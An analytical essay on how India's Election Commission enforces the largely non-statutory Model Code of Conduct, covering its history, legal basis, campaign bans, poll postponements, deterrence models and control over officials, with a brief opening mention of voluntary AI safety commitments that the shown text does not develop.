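# When unenforceable codes of conduct constrain powerful actors: electoral codes and voluntary AI commitments

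## What the Model Code is, and why anyone would obey it

The Model Code of Conduct for the Guidance of Political Parties and Candidates (the Model Code) is India's set of rules for conduct during elections. The Election Commission of India (the Commission), the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, applies it from the day it announces an election schedule until that election ends (the code period). The rules cover speeches, processions, polling day, manifestos and how governments may use public money and public employees while their parties campaign. Parliament has never enacted them, and breaking them is not in itself a crime. The Commission has still used them to halt government payments and to stop leading politicians from campaigning, though other politicians have ignored them with little visible consequence. Companies that develop the most capable AI models have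 made similar safety promises, which are public and mostly voluntary. Both cases raise the question of why a powerful actor would follow a rule that no court will enforce.

Under Part VII of the Model Code, from the moment the Commission announces an election, ministers may not announce financial grants "in any form or promises thereof", lay foundation stones, promise roads or drinking water, or make ad hoc appointments that could sway voters towards the party in power (Election Commission of India, *Compendium of Instructions On Model Code of Conduct*, 2024).

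In November 2023 the Commission applied the rule to T. Harish Rao, finance minister of the southern state of Telangana and a candidate in the state election. His government wanted to pay out the winter instalment of Rythu Bandhu, a subsidy for farmers who own land, just before the vote. The Wire put the sum at 73.5 billion rupees (nearly 900 million US dollars at the time), for close to six million farmers. The Commission agreed on the condition that the state did not publicise the payment, Deccan Herald reported. Rao then announced that the money would reach farmers' accounts before they had finished their breakfast and tea. On 27 November, three days before polling, the Commission withdrew its permission and barred any payment until the Model Code ceased to apply in Telangana. It found that Rao had broken both Part VII and the conditions of the approval.

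The order followed a complaint from the rival Congress party, according to South First's *Setback for BRS as Election Commission withdraws consent* (2023). Rao's party, the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), appealed to the Commission within hours. The party argued that Rao had merely thanked the Commission for allowing the payment and that the scheme was an old one, according to South First's *KCR blames Congress as ECI halts release of Rythu Bandhu funds*. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court has observed that parties may not use even ongoing welfare schemes as election propaganda, according to Bar and Bench's *Moral or Model Code of Conduct*.

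The Commission could stop the payment, but there was no obvious charge to bring against Rao, because announcing a farm payment is not a crime in India.

In other cases, police have looked for a crime to charge, usually under section 188 of the Indian Penal Code, the criminal code in force until July 2024. Section 188 punishes disobedience to an order that a public servant has lawfully issued. The penalty is small, at up to a month in prison or a fine of up to 200 rupees, rising to six months or 1,000 rupees if the disobedience endangers life or threatens a riot. The charge also tends to fail in court. The Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Dr.Gautam Kalloo vs The State Of Madhya Pradesh* (2009) arose from a complaint against a state agriculture minister and two university officials over a decision, made after the election announcement, to raise the intake of a horticulture diploma from 40 to 50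 students. The judge quashed the investigation of the two officials because extra diploma seats were not among the acts that Part VII forbids, section 188 applies only where someone has disobeyed an actual order, and a court could take up the case only on a written complaint from the Commission's secretary or a superior, not on a police report.

Seventeen years later the same defects were still causing cases to fail. The Jharkhand High Court's *Parmanand Singh Versus The State of Jharkhand* (2026) concerned a school principal who had held a meeting in the school hall without asking permission during the 2024 national election. The meeting marked the birthday of B. R. Ambedkar, the principal drafter of India's Constitution. Police charged the principal, and a man who had posted about the meeting online, with disobeying an order, undue influence and unauthorised election spending. After the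 case had run for more than two years, the judge assumed every allegation was true and still found no offence. Nobody could identify the order the men had disobeyed or the officer who had issued it.

In July 2025, a magistrate in Jammu and Kashmir went further than the two High Courts in a case against a state legislator over a rally without permission. SCC Online's *Read why J&K Court did not take cognizance against PDP MLA* reports that the magistrate held that the Model Code is guidance for parties and cannot be an "order" under section 188 at all. A judgment on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian case law, contains the same reasoning and adds that the parties consented to abide by the principles. A magistrate's ruling carries little weight as precedent. Under the High Courts' reasoning, a prosecution for defying an officer could still succeed if the officer issued a particular order,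 the accused knew of it and defied it, and the same officer then filed the complaint. The Madhya Pradesh judge also left the Commission free to take its own action against the university officials.

### How the text grew

The Model Code began as an agreement among competing parties. Before the Kerala state election of 1960, the state's administration worked out a draft code with the parties on matters such as processions, speeches and posters. Kerala was then under direct rule from Delhi, so no party held the state government. That may be why the draft dealt with how parties treat one another and barely covered the misuse of office. For the general election of 1962, the Commission circulated the code to recognised parties and state governments across the country.

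The Commission first issued a text in its own name, the "Minimum Code of Conduct", on 26 September 1968 for the mid-term elections of 1968–69, according to its own history, *Leap of Faith*, as quoted by Firstpost. Revisions followed in 1979, 1982, 1991 and 2013. The 1979 revision added the part on the party in power, meaning the party or coalition that runs the national or state government during the election. Until then the rules had bound contestants more or less equally. The new part put duties on whoever held office, which benefited everyone else.

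The part on manifestos originated in a Supreme Court case about election giveaways in the state of Tamil Nadu. In July 2013 the Court held that a promise in a manifesto cannot be a "corrupt practice" under election law, but that giveaways shake "the root of free and fair elections to a large degree". It directed the Commission to write guidelines in consultation with the parties. Some parties supported guidelines, while others insisted that making such offers to voters was their right and their duty. The Commission issued the guidelines anyway in February 2014. Consensus therefore explains the oldest parts of the Model Code much better than the newest one.

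The eight parts take up six pages of the compendium:

- Part I, on general conduct, bars appeals to caste or religious feeling, attacks on opponents' private lives and the disruption of rival meetings.
- Parts II and III deal with meetings and processions, mostly by requiring organisers to tell the police in advance and to keep to agreed routes.
- Part IV covers polling day, down to the plain white paper of the slips that parties hand to voters, and Part V keeps everyone except voters out of polling booths unless they hold a pass.
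- Part VI tells candidates that they can take complaints to the Commission's observers.
- Part VII binds the party in power. Besides the ban on new grants, ministers may not combine official visits with campaigning, use government vehicles or aircraft for the party, monopolise public grounds and helipads, or buy advertisements with public money.
- Part VIII covers manifestos.

The Commission has supplemented those six pages with nearly two hundred more, containing 66 letters and instructions that turn general phrases into tasks with deadlines. For the Karnataka state election of 2023, officials had 24 hours from the announcement to clear political posters from government premises, 48 hours for other public property and 72 hours for unauthorised ones on private property. Within the same 72 hours, they had to list which public works had already started on the ground and which had not. Officials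 can use this list to apply the ban on new schemes. If someone complains that a minister has launched a road, they can check whether work on it had already started.

### Three kinds of provision

The Model Code's provisions work in quite different ways, though people often call the whole of it unenforceable. There is good authority for the general idea. Casemine's *Violations of the Model Code of Conduct in India* cites the Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *R. Sai Bharathi v. J. Jayalalitha*, which treated codes of conduct as guidelines or conventions and not as "law" that could make a person "legally bound". That case was about a code for ministers who buy government property, not about elections.

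Some of the Model Code's rules repeat existing law. Under Part I, parties must not bribe, intimidate or impersonate voters, or hold public meetings in the 48 hours before the polls close. Even without the Code, bribery would be an offence under the criminal code, and a candidate who bribed voters could lose the seat through an election petition, the court challenge that follows a poll. The ban on stirring up hatred between religious communities likewise overlaps with an offence in the Representation of the People Act 1951, India's main election statute. The Model Code serves as a reminder of these rules, which are enforceable because the Commission can have district officials file a police case under the underlying law. The Kochi Post's *The Will of the Election Commission and the Model Code of Conduct* describes this as one of the Commission's two regular methods.

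Other provisions have no statute behind them, but the Commission can back them with its own powers under Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. In *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1978), the Supreme Court read the article as letting the Commission act where election law is silent. Most of Part VII falls into this category. Courts will not fine a minister for promising a road, but the Commission can refuse or withdraw permission for a payment, as it did in Telangana. It can also censure the minister or impose a campaign ban, which bars a named politician from campaigning for a set number of hours. The most severe sanction on paper is in paragraph 16A of the 1968 Symbols Order, which lets the Commission suspend or withdraw a party's recognition for defying the Model Code or the Commission's lawful directions.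 A party that loses recognition also loses the exclusive right to its symbol, which many voters use to find the party on the ballot.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the Commission can deregister a party only in three narrow circumstances, so a party will not normally lose its registration for breaching the Model Code. An earlier decision, *Election Commission of India v. Ashok Kumar* (2000), bars courts from intervening in an ongoing election unless doing so would help the election proceed. A politician banned from campaigning may therefore not get a full hearing until after the vote, even though the ban takes effect immediately, when campaigning matters most.

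The Commission also widens this group of rules over time. On 9 November 2026 it wrote to five states with elections due and, without any legislation, extended the restrictions on serving civil servants to retired officials whom state governments had rehired. The Hitavada's *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026) traces the letter to complaints that such officials had called election officers to meetings during past code periods. They are now barred from doing so and from campaigning. As for the penalty, Hindustan Times' *MCC also applies to retired govt servants engaged by states* (2026) quotes the wording that breaches "shall be viewed seriously", and the Commission decides what "seriously" means.

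The remaining provisions rest on consent and opinion alone. The manifesto guidelines are the clearest example. They say a manifesto "should" avoid promises likely to exert undue influence on voters, and "it is expected" that it will indicate how the party would pay for what it offers. The guidelines attach no consequence to a manifesto that gives no figures. The Supreme Court remarked in 2013 that parties usually publish manifestos before an election is announced, when the Commission strictly speaking has no authority over them, so the Court had to make an exception for manifestos. Part I has similar passages, such as the request that parties confine criticism of one another to policies, programme and past record. The only penalty for breaking these provisions is the support that voters withdraw, which may be none.

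Only this last group of rules is strictly "unenforceable", and which rules belong to it can change. A rule against personal abuse belongs there only as long as the Commission does no more than urge politicians to follow it. The Election Commission of India cited that rule in a document addressed to K. Chandrasekhar Rao, the BRS leader, in which it also mentioned cautioning him in May 2019 and sending him an advisory in November 2023. A caution leaves the rule backed only by opinion, whereas a campaign ban for the same words would enforce it. A politician deciding whether to obey therefore can't rely on the legal text alone and has to guess what the Commission will do.

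### What a breach costs

Economists have a standard way to model that guess. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under uncertainty, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. This explains, without any theory about its leaders' honesty, why the same party might obey the Model Code in one state and not in another.

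A simple version for a code without legal force goes like this. An actor breaks the rule if

B > d × (R + e × S)

where

- B is what the actor gains from the breach, for instance votes from a well-timed payment;
- d is the chance that someone notices the breach in time for a response to matter;
- R is the cost of being publicly named as a rule-breaker;
- e is the chance that the enforcer escalates against this particular actor, moving from a warning to something costlier;
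- S is the cost of that heavier sanction.

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters. Suppose an actor gains 10 from a breach, and the chance that it is noticed in time is 0.9. The actor loses 2 from being publicly named and 40 from the heavier sanction, which the enforcer would impose three times in ten. The expected loss is then 0.9 × (2 + 0.3 × 40) = 12.6. That is more than 10, so the actor complies. The other rows each change one number.

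| Situation | B | d | R | e | S | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer fairly willing to escalate | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.3 | 40 | 12.6 | Complies |
| Enforcer fears this actor | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.05 | 40 | 3.6 | Breaks the rule |
| Supporters applaud the breach | 10 | 0.9 | −3 | 0.3 | 40 | 8.1 | Breaks the rule |
| Notice often comes too late | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 40 | 8.4 | Breaks the rule |

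The rule, the penalty and the publicity are the same in the second row as in the first, but the enforcer hesitates to act against this actor, perhaps because the actor runs the national government. With the other numbers fixed, the actor complies only if e is above roughly 0.23. A harsher penalty could in principle make up for a timid enforcer, but with e at 0.05 the sanction S would have to be about 182 instead of 40. e and S are also unlikely to be independent, because an enforcer may be more reluctant to use a more drastic sanction. The leaders of a large national party know that withdrawing its recognition would be a very big step.

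The third row covers a politician whose supporters enjoy the offence. A speech against a religious minority may draw a public rebuke that the speaker's own voters take as a recommendation. R is then negative because the publicity helps the offender, and e has to rise to about 0.35 before the rule holds. The sign of R can also be disputed at the time. When the Commission stopped the Telangana payment, the BRS blamed the Congress for taking money from farmers, trying to shift the damage from the publicity onto the party that had complained.

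The fourth row has a real counterpart, also from Telangana. Before the Hyderabad city elections of 2020, the state government announced 10,000 rupees for each household hit by floods. The state's own election commission, a separate body that runs municipal polls, stopped the payments midway. By then, according to The Wire, 664,000 families had received 6.64 billion rupees. The commission did apply the rule, but voters had already received a large part of B.

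Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity, which he said none of the prominent theories helped explain. In his own model, the pattern depends on offenders' taste for risk. In the formula above, doubling e has the same effect as doubling S, because the two enter only as a product. A cautious party leader would give a small chance of disaster more weight than the formula does, and one who likes risk would give it less.

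The other half of Becker's analysis is that enforcement uses up the enforcer's resources. In March 2009 the Commission complained to its chief officers in the states that they were forwarding so many queries about the Model Code that its staff had practically no time for anything else. Overloaded staff notice fewer breaches in time and are more hesitant about confronting violators, so both d and e fall.

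Nobody has measured these quantities for Indian elections in a way that would give true values for the table. The formula is useful for showing which quantities to examine. But it treats each breach as a single decision by one actor facing one enforcer, which leaves out the fact that parties meet again at the next election, often with their positions reversed.

### Rivals who want each other bound

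A different tradition in political science starts from that fact. Barry Weingast, in "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (1997), asked why rulers respect limits that no higher power enforces. A ruler can get away with abusing one group as long as the others stand aside. Limits hold when the groups agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and resist together when they see one, and a written rule helps by giving them all the same definition. James Fearon's "Self-Enforcing Democracy" (2011) gives elections a similar role, because a government that cancels or rigs a regular vote gives its citizens a common signal to protest. In both cases the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it because of how the others would react to a breach.

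On this account, each party accepts the Model Code's limits on itself in exchange for limits on its rivals. Another example with invented numbers shows when the bargain holds. Suppose misuse of office is worth 10 to the party in power, as before, and harms the party in opposition by 15. If one party cheats, restraint ends and whoever governs cheats at every later election. Suppose also that a party expects to be in opposition at 60 per cent of those elections. Without the Model Code, it would lose an average of 0.6 × 15 = 9 per election and gain an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4, a net loss of 5. If it values each election at 80 per cent of the one before, those future losses add up to 20 in today's terms. Cheating now brings only 10, so the party complies even without a Commission.

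The bargain is fragile, though. A party that expects to be in opposition only 30 per cent of the time would be better off if everyone cheated, so it has no reason of this kind to comply. Impatience also weakens the bargain. National elections come every five years, and a leader who gives the next one half the weight of this one counts the future loss as only 5, against a gain of 10 today.

Some of the record fits this account well. The parties of Kerala agreed on rules in 1960, long before the Commission made a habit of punishing anyone, and judges still say the parties consented to the Model Code. Its wording is softest on manifestos, where the parties could not agree. Rival parties also do much of the monitoring. In Telangana, the Congress first asked the Commission to ensure that all such cash transfers were finished by early November, then complained about Rao.

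Mutual restraint does not explain other facts well. The rules on the party in power had been in the text since 1979, but the Commission began to enforce the Model Code much more strictly only from 1991. If mutual restraint had been enough, the Commission would have had little to enforce. Rao's government also had good reason to think about its next spell in opposition, but it publicised the payment anyway, and it took an order to stop the money.

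The two explanations can both be partly right. A party that wants its rivals bound will report them, which raises d, and will hesitate to attack a Commission it may need next time, which makes it easier for the Commission to escalate. The explanations differ for a dominant party that expects to stay in office for years. Mutual restraint gives such a party no reason to obey, but deterrence still can if the Commission is willing to act against it.

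## Escalation: from a warning to a cancelled poll

The Commission has seven main responses to a breach of the Model Code, which the table lists roughly in order of how severely they affect the offender. Nobody seems to have kept a systematic count of the milder ones, so the last column gives known cases rather than totals.

| Response | Legal basis | Speed | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory or caution | General supervision under Article 324 | Days | Routine |
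| Notice to explain | Article 324 | Days, plus time to reply | Routine |
| Censure | Article 324 | About a week after the speech in 2019 | The politicians banned in April 2019, among others |
| Police complaint | Criminal code or the Representation of the People Act 1951 | Quick to file, often years to finish | Regular |
| Campaign ban | Article 324 | Hours, once the Commission decides | Two in April 2014, four on 15 April 2019 |
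| Postponed or cancelled poll | Article 324, sometimes with sections of the 1951 Act | Immediate, but a court may reverse it the same day | Several between 1991 and 1995 |
| Loss of party recognition | Paragraph 16A | Months | One suspension, in 2015, over missing accounts |

The consequences for an offender do not grow steadily with each step. A police complaint sounds graver than a censure, but the failed prosecutions under section 188 suggest that a politician has little to fear from one before polling day. The Commission still files such complaints because, as Vardhan explains in *Election Commission’s model code*, the criminal code and the 1951 Act contain penalties that the Model Code lacks. Postponing a poll is far more drastic, but it harms every candidate and voter in the constituency, including whoever complained, and may even suit an offender who expected to lose. The campaign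 ban is the only severe response that hurts the offender alone before the vote.

### Seshan's enforcement, 1991 to 1996

The Commission rarely asserted itself before T. N. Seshan, a career civil servant, became its head, the Chief Election Commissioner, at the end of 1990. A later commissioner recalled that in the 1970s and 1980s the Chief Election Commissioner could be found waiting outside the law minister's door. *From Quiescent Bureaucracy to Powerful Institution*, which reports this recollection and draws on interviews with six chief election commissioners, attributes the change first to weaker governments. The Congress party's share of the national vote fell from 45 per cent in 1952 to 36 per cent in 1991, and every national government from 1989 to 2014 was a coalition. Such governments found it harder to rein in an assertive Commission, and small parties wanted a referee they could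 trust more than the officials of a hostile state government. The study also gives Seshan much of the credit, since a more cautious commissioner might not have used the opportunity. The Election Commission of India's *Leap of Faith* describes his strategy as rigorous enforcement of the Model Code combined with wide publicity.

He did this without any new law. In May 1990 the law minister, Dinesh Goswami, had introduced a bill to make the main abuses in Part VII punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament did not pass it, and about a decade later the Commission argued against giving the Model Code statutory force. It said that campaigns last 14 days, so a court would rule only after violators had gained from the breach. A. G. Noorani, a lawyer and fierce critic of Seshan who tells this history in Frontline (2009), says the Commission had by then experienced power and did not want to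 give it up.

Seshan's strongest power was his control over when elections took place, because a government could ignore a reprimand but could not hold an election without him. On 21 May 1991, in the middle of a general election, he cancelled polls under Article 324 and four sections of the 1951 Act, according to a judgment on Indian Kanoon. He also called off the elections in Punjab about twelve hours before they were due, according to a complaint by a member of the upper house of Parliament in the Rajya Sabha's *Postponement of Election by the Chief Election Commissioner* (1993).

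In April 1993 Seshan halted the by-election in Kalka, a seat in the Haryana state assembly, where polling was due on 19 May. A candidate challenged his order in the Punjab and Haryana High Court, which on 29 April, without first hearing the Commission, ordered the election to continue. On 5 May, in *Chief Election Commissioner Vs. Sat Pal* (1993), the Supreme Court of India set the High Court's order aside because the matter was too serious to decide after hearing only one side. It sent the case back and took no view on whether Seshan had been right. Five days later L. K. Advani, a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, spoke in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, about what was probably the same election. According to the house's record, *Cancellation of By-elections* (1993), he said that the Commission and the courts had cancelled and revived it in turn,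 and that it was on its way back to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court's order confirms that Seshan stopped the poll in Kalka, but not that he did so because of a breach of the Model Code, since the Court noted only that he had acted "on certain grounds". The ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, states in general terms that the Commission has sometimes postponed polls over gross violations.

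Two postponements in the southern state of Tamil Nadu come closer. In the debate where Advani spoke, a member of the state's ruling party complained that one reason for postponing the Ranipet by-election was the naming of a new district after a local leader, although Ranipet was not in that district. The official reason for postponing the Palani by-election was drought. A Congress member defended that decision by alleging that the state had announced schemes worth 4.5 billion rupees after the election was called. Part VII forbids such announcements. Both men had a party interest in their version, but both assumed that favours to voters could get a constituency's poll postponed.

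The biggest confrontation was about police. On 27 July 1993 Seshan ordered the national Home Ministry to send "fully adequate" forces to Palani and Ranipet without waiting for the state to ask. The ministry sent seven companies, the number the state had by then requested, and questioned his power to demand more. A minister told the Lok Sabha (1993) that on 2 August Seshan suspended every election under the Commission's control until the government accepted his reading of the law. One member of the upper house counted 31 suspended contests, called the suspension a strike and wanted Seshan arrested under a law on essential services.

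The Bombay High Court stayed the order the same day for a seat that was due to vote the next morning. The Madras High Court stayed it for Tamil Nadu. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court on 20 August, in *Election Commission Of India v. State Of Tamil Nadu And Ors* (1993), the Commission was asking for 17 companies of police. The government agreed to provide them "as a one-time exercise", and the judges told the Commission to fix the polling dates. They added that its assessment of security needs should normally prevail, but that such disputes should not become "public confrontations". The Model Code had played no part in the dispute, but every party now knew that Seshan would stop an election over a disagreement with the national government.

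In January 1995 he used the same threat to keep the national government from influencing voters. According to Frontline, he told it not to present its budget until five states had finished voting on 11 March, and told the press that he could postpone the elections if the government went ahead. That same winter he refused to call elections in Bihar and Orissa until officials certified that every eligible voter had a photo identity card (Supreme Court of India, 1995).

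Politicians adjusted their behaviour. When the Commission announced the dates of a later election, Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao was about to lay the foundation stone of a 70-billion-rupee oil refinery in Amethi, a Congress stronghold. He called off the ceremony the next day (Outlook, *A Failed Gambit*), although no court would have punished him for going.

### Paragraph 16A

Withholding elections hurt everyone, but in February 1994 Seshan added a sanction aimed at parties themselves, the loss of recognition under paragraph 16A. The Commission can impose it on a party that defies either the Model Code or the Commission's own directions, but the Election Commission of India's *Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Amendment Order, 1994* (1994) requires it to give the party a reasonable chance to explain itself first.

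The only known suspension came in 2015, when the National People's Party, a recognised party in the small state of Meghalaya, ignored the Commission's directions to file its accounts for the 2014 general election. Deccan Herald quoted the Commission as calling this its first suspension of a party's recognition, and an official as saying that the party could reverse it by filing. The accounts had been due in August 2014. The Commission sent its formal notice in March 2015, and the party then missed two more deadlines, in April and May. The process took more than eight months, which is too slow to restrain anyone during a campaign of a few weeks.

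The Commission once threatened a large party over the Model Code itself. In 2004 it sent Sonia Gandhi, then president of the Congress, a notice about alleged misuse of a state government's aircraft and asked why her party should keep its recognition as a national party. Noorani calls this "an empty threat", and the Commission confirmed in 2015 that no suspension followed. No later case has come to light, so the Commission has apparently never applied paragraph 16A to a breach of the Model Code. Vardhan's practical explanation is that using it mid-election would start long court proceedings while the polls had to go ahead on time. It would also hurt all of the party's candidates, including those who had done nothing wrong.

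In the previous section's example, a sanction that imposed a loss of 40 and was applied three times in ten added 12 to the offender's expected loss. If losing recognition meant a loss of 1,000 on the same invented scale, it would deter a party just as much if the party put the chance at 1.2 per cent, since 0.012 × 1,000 is also 12. An unused sanction can therefore still matter, provided that parties think their chance of facing it is about one in eighty. After more than thirty years and one public threat that was not carried out, a large party has good reason to put the chance lower than that. A small party that remembers 2015 might be more careful, at least with its accounts.

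### 15 and 16 April 2019

During the 2019 general election, the Commission's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the Commission could do very little about hate speech, but it showed the same day that it could do more.

The escalation began in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, where on 5 April the Commission warned the chief minister, Yogi Adityanath of the BJP, to be careful in future. On 7 April Mayawati, leader of the rival Bahujan Samaj Party, asked Muslims at a rally to vote as a bloc for her coalition. On 9 April Adityanath invoked Ali, whom Muslims revere, and the Hindu god Bajrang Bali in a speech, and spoke of a "green virus". The Commission sent both politicians notices. The Leaflet's *After saying they were “toothless”, EC bars Mayawati and Yogi Adityanath* (2019) dates Mayawati's notice to 11 April, and she had until the next day to answer.

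On the morning of 15 April the Supreme Court heard a petition from a yoga teacher living in the United Arab Emirates, who wanted strict action against parties that appealed to caste and religion. The judges asked what the Commission had done about Mayawati. Mohan and Aryan quote the exchange in *EC restrains Adityanath, Mayawati, Azam Khan, Maneka from poll campaigning*. The Commission's lawyer said its power was "very limited". It could send notices and advisories and, after a repeat offence, file a complaint, but it could not withdraw a party's recognition or disqualify a candidate. The bench replied, "So you are basically saying you are toothless and powerless against hate speeches," and threatened to summon the Chief Election Commissioner within half an hour.

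The lawyer's list left out the Commission's power, held since 1994 under paragraph 16A, to withdraw a party's recognition. It also left out that in April 2014 the Commission had banned two politicians, Amit Shah of the BJP and Azam Khan of the Samajwadi Party, from campaigning in the same state.

By the afternoon the Commission had banned Adityanath from campaigning for 72 hours and Mayawati for 48, from six the next morning. Officials said Adityanath's ban was longer because he had already received a caution. The order against him cited Article 324 and covered rallies, road shows, interviews and statements in any medium, including social media. Later that day the Commission banned Khan for 72 hours, for indecent remarks about the woman standing against him, and Maneka Gandhi, a minister in the national government, for 48 hours, for remarks with a communal slant.

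On 16 April the same judges said they were satisfied. "It seems you have got your powers back," they told the Commission, Satya Prakash reported. The Commission's lawyer agreed, saying, "We have found we have several powers." Mayawati's lawyer called her ban "extremely drastic" and asked for a hearing at two that afternoon because her rallies were already scheduled. The judges told her to file a separate petition.

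No rule changed between the morning and the afternoon of 15 April. The Commission could move quickly because it had already sent out notices, but that does not explain why it waited until judges threatened to summon its head. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. ThePrint's *Election Commission does have special powers but they aren’t absolute* pointed out that the Court was about to examine the Commission's powers, which gave the Commission a strong reason to show that it had some. It may also have felt safer acting because judges who had just complained of inaction were unlikely to lift a ban. Either way, the Court made escalation more likely without any change to the code. But the pressure came from one private petitioner and impatient judges, and the Commission can't count on either at the next election.

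### Do campaign bans deter?

There is little evidence on whether sanctions prevent repeat offences, and it is not encouraging. Adityanath offended again four days after his caution of 5 April. Khan, who was banned in 2014, was banned again in 2019.

The 2014 bans seem to have had no fixed end, which gave the politicians a reason to make promises to the Commission. Shah got his ban lifted within days by assuring the Commission that he would not disturb public order, while Khan gave no such assurance and stayed banned. The Commission's four bans in 2019 expired on their own, so nobody had to promise anything.

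These cases can't settle the question, because they involve only five politicians over two elections, and the Commission naturally bans the people most likely to offend again. Nobody can count the speeches that Khan, or others who saw what happened to him, decided to tone down. The penalty was also fairly light. Voting in 2019 stretched over 39 days, so a 72-hour ban took away about 8 per cent of that time. A politician whose supporters enjoy the offending speech might accept that loss, although missing the last rallies before a local vote could hurt much more than the percentage suggests. The evidence supports the conclusion that a ban reliably keeps a politician from speaking at rallies for a few days, but there is little sign that it changes what the politician says afterwards.

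### Does Article 324 allow such penalties?

Noorani goes further and denies that the Commission had the right to punish anyone for breaking the Model Code. He argues that the parties agreed to it voluntarily, and that neither the 1951 Act nor Article 324 sets a penalty for breaking it.

The case usually cited in reply is *Mohinder Singh Gill*, in which the Commission cancelled a poll it judged too badly compromised to stand and ordered a new one across the whole constituency. According to the Supreme Court of India, the appellant called this arbitrary. The Court called Article 324 "a reservoir of power" for gaps in election law, but held that the Commission must follow that law where it exists. The judges also said they were not making the Commission a "constitutional despot".

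It is unclear how far this covers a campaign ban. Unlike a new vote, which repairs a damaged election, a ban penalises a speaker. The law also already covers some hate speech, since the 1951 Act makes stirring up religious hatred an offence and leaves the punishment to a court. A defender of the bans could answer that no statute protects the remaining weeks of a campaign while the case is in court, and that a short ban prevents further harm. This seems the better reading for a ban of two or three days, but a ban lasting until polling day would be much harder to defend.

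Paragraph 16A is more open to legal challenge. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission cannot take over "a purely legislative activity" even where no law covers the matter. Noorani concludes that paragraph 16A is void, because Seshan was in effect legislating, went beyond what an order about symbols can cover and infringed the freedom to form associations. A ruling from before Seshan took office had already weakened the first argument. Bhat (2021), in *Governing Democracy Outside the Law*, describes a 1985 case, *Kanhaiyalal Omar*, in which the Court upheld the Symbols Order as a valid use of Article 324 and held that not every rule of conduct counts as legislation. But paragraph 16A was not yet part of the order, so the judges did not consider whether a party could lose its recognition for bad behaviour.

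The Court has since both restrained and encouraged the Commission. In April 1994, after a complaint from the state of Andhra Pradesh, it told the Commission to ask the judges for directions if it thought a state government had broken the Model Code, "instead of taking action by itself". In 1999 the Commission tried to stop the media from publishing exit polls during an election. According to ThePrint, the judges asked why it issued orders it could not enforce, and the Commission withdrew the ban. In 2019 the Court praised the Commission for punishing four politicians. By the time of Joseph's 2023 judgment in *Anoop Baranwal versus Union of India*, lawyers were listing campaign bans and paragraph 16A among the Commission's existing powers to argue that its members needed a more independent appointment process.

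Bhat finds that the courts have consistently deferred to the Commission, and Noorani adds that no party dares to challenge it. The length of the bans probably matters too. When the Supreme Court told Mayawati to file a separate petition, her 48-hour campaign ban had already started, and a full hearing on the Commission's powers would almost certainly have come after it ended.

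## Control over the officials who carry out decisions

A campaign ban punishes a politician who has already spoken, but the Commission can often stop a government decision before it takes effect, because a minister needs officials to carry it out. A new subsidy, for example, needs a department to list the recipients, a finance officer to release the money and district staff to distribute it. Any of them can refuse, stall or ask the Commission first.

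To use invented numbers, suppose a forbidden payment must pass through four officials, and each has a one in four chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the payment goes through only about 32 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). It is much more likely to go through if a minister has put loyal people in all four posts, so it also matters who controls appointments during an election.

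### The legal basis

Parliament gave the Commission authority over election staff through two sections that took effect on 15 March 1989. Section 13CC of the Representation of the People Act 1950 covers officers and staff who prepare electoral rolls and conduct elections. Section 28A of the 1951 Act covers polling staff, the returning officers who run the election in each constituency, and any police officer the state government designates for the election. Both sections treat these people as on loan to the Commission and subject to its "control, superintendence and discipline".

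Neither section covers civil servants who are not conducting an election, such as an official who processes farm subsidies. But the same people often do both election work and ordinary administration. The collector, who heads a district's administration, usually also serves as its district election officer. A collector who helps the party in power with a scheme therefore risks trouble with the body that supervises their election work.

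The Commission has read its authority broadly. In January 1993 it told the states that all police with a part in election arrangements, from the director general down to constables, were "by law officers of the Commission". Section 28A mentions only police designated by the state. It also applies only from the formal notification of an election, whereas the Model Code applies from the announcement, which can come three weeks earlier. Between those dates, the Commission has to rely on section 13CC, which has no fixed starting date, or on Article 324.

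The sections also left open what "discipline" meant. On 4 August 1993, two days after Seshan suspended all elections over the police dispute, the Attorney General addressed the question in the Lok Sabha. Banerjee (1993) quoted K. M. Munshi, one of the Constitution's drafters, who had said that an election department was "not like a judiciary" and that holding elections was the government's job. In July 2000 the law minister, Arun Jaitley, confirmed that the Commission had repeatedly demanded full administrative control over poll staff, according to the Lok Sabha's *EC Control on Staff on Election Duty* (2000).

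The two sides settled that September, and the Supreme Court recorded the terms. The Department of Personnel & Training's *Disciplinary Jurisdiction of CAT/Election Commission of India* sets them out. The Commission may suspend an official on election duty for insubordination or neglect, or replace the official and send a report on their conduct to their home service. It can only recommend further punishment, and the official's employer must report back within six months. Since 2008 the employer has also had to consult the Commission before closing a case based only on the official's written explanation. The official's own government therefore decides the final penalty, and it may be the government the official was trying to help.

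### How a department asks for permission

The Election Commission of India regulates public works according to how far along they were when it announced the election. For example, if workers had already started building a bypass, they can continue without permission. If the state roads department had only invited bids, it may evaluate them but needs permission to award the contract. If it had not invited bids, it needs permission to do so.

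The rules are hardest to apply when the department has awarded a contract but the builder has not started work. One paragraph of the 2024 instructions allows such work to begin once the department has informed the Commission, as long as the funding and approvals are complete and the contract penalises delay. Another prohibits starting any work that had not already begun on the ground, so an official who reads both has good reason to ask whether the work may start.

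A state department must send its proposal to a screening committee rather than directly to the Commission. The committee has three civil servants and no ministers: the chief secretary (who heads the state's administration), the secretary of the department concerned, and the secretary for general administration. They check the proposal against the Commission's existing instructions. If they clear it, they send it to the state's Chief Electoral Officer with a note on why it can't wait until after the election. That officer forwards it to the Commission with comments.

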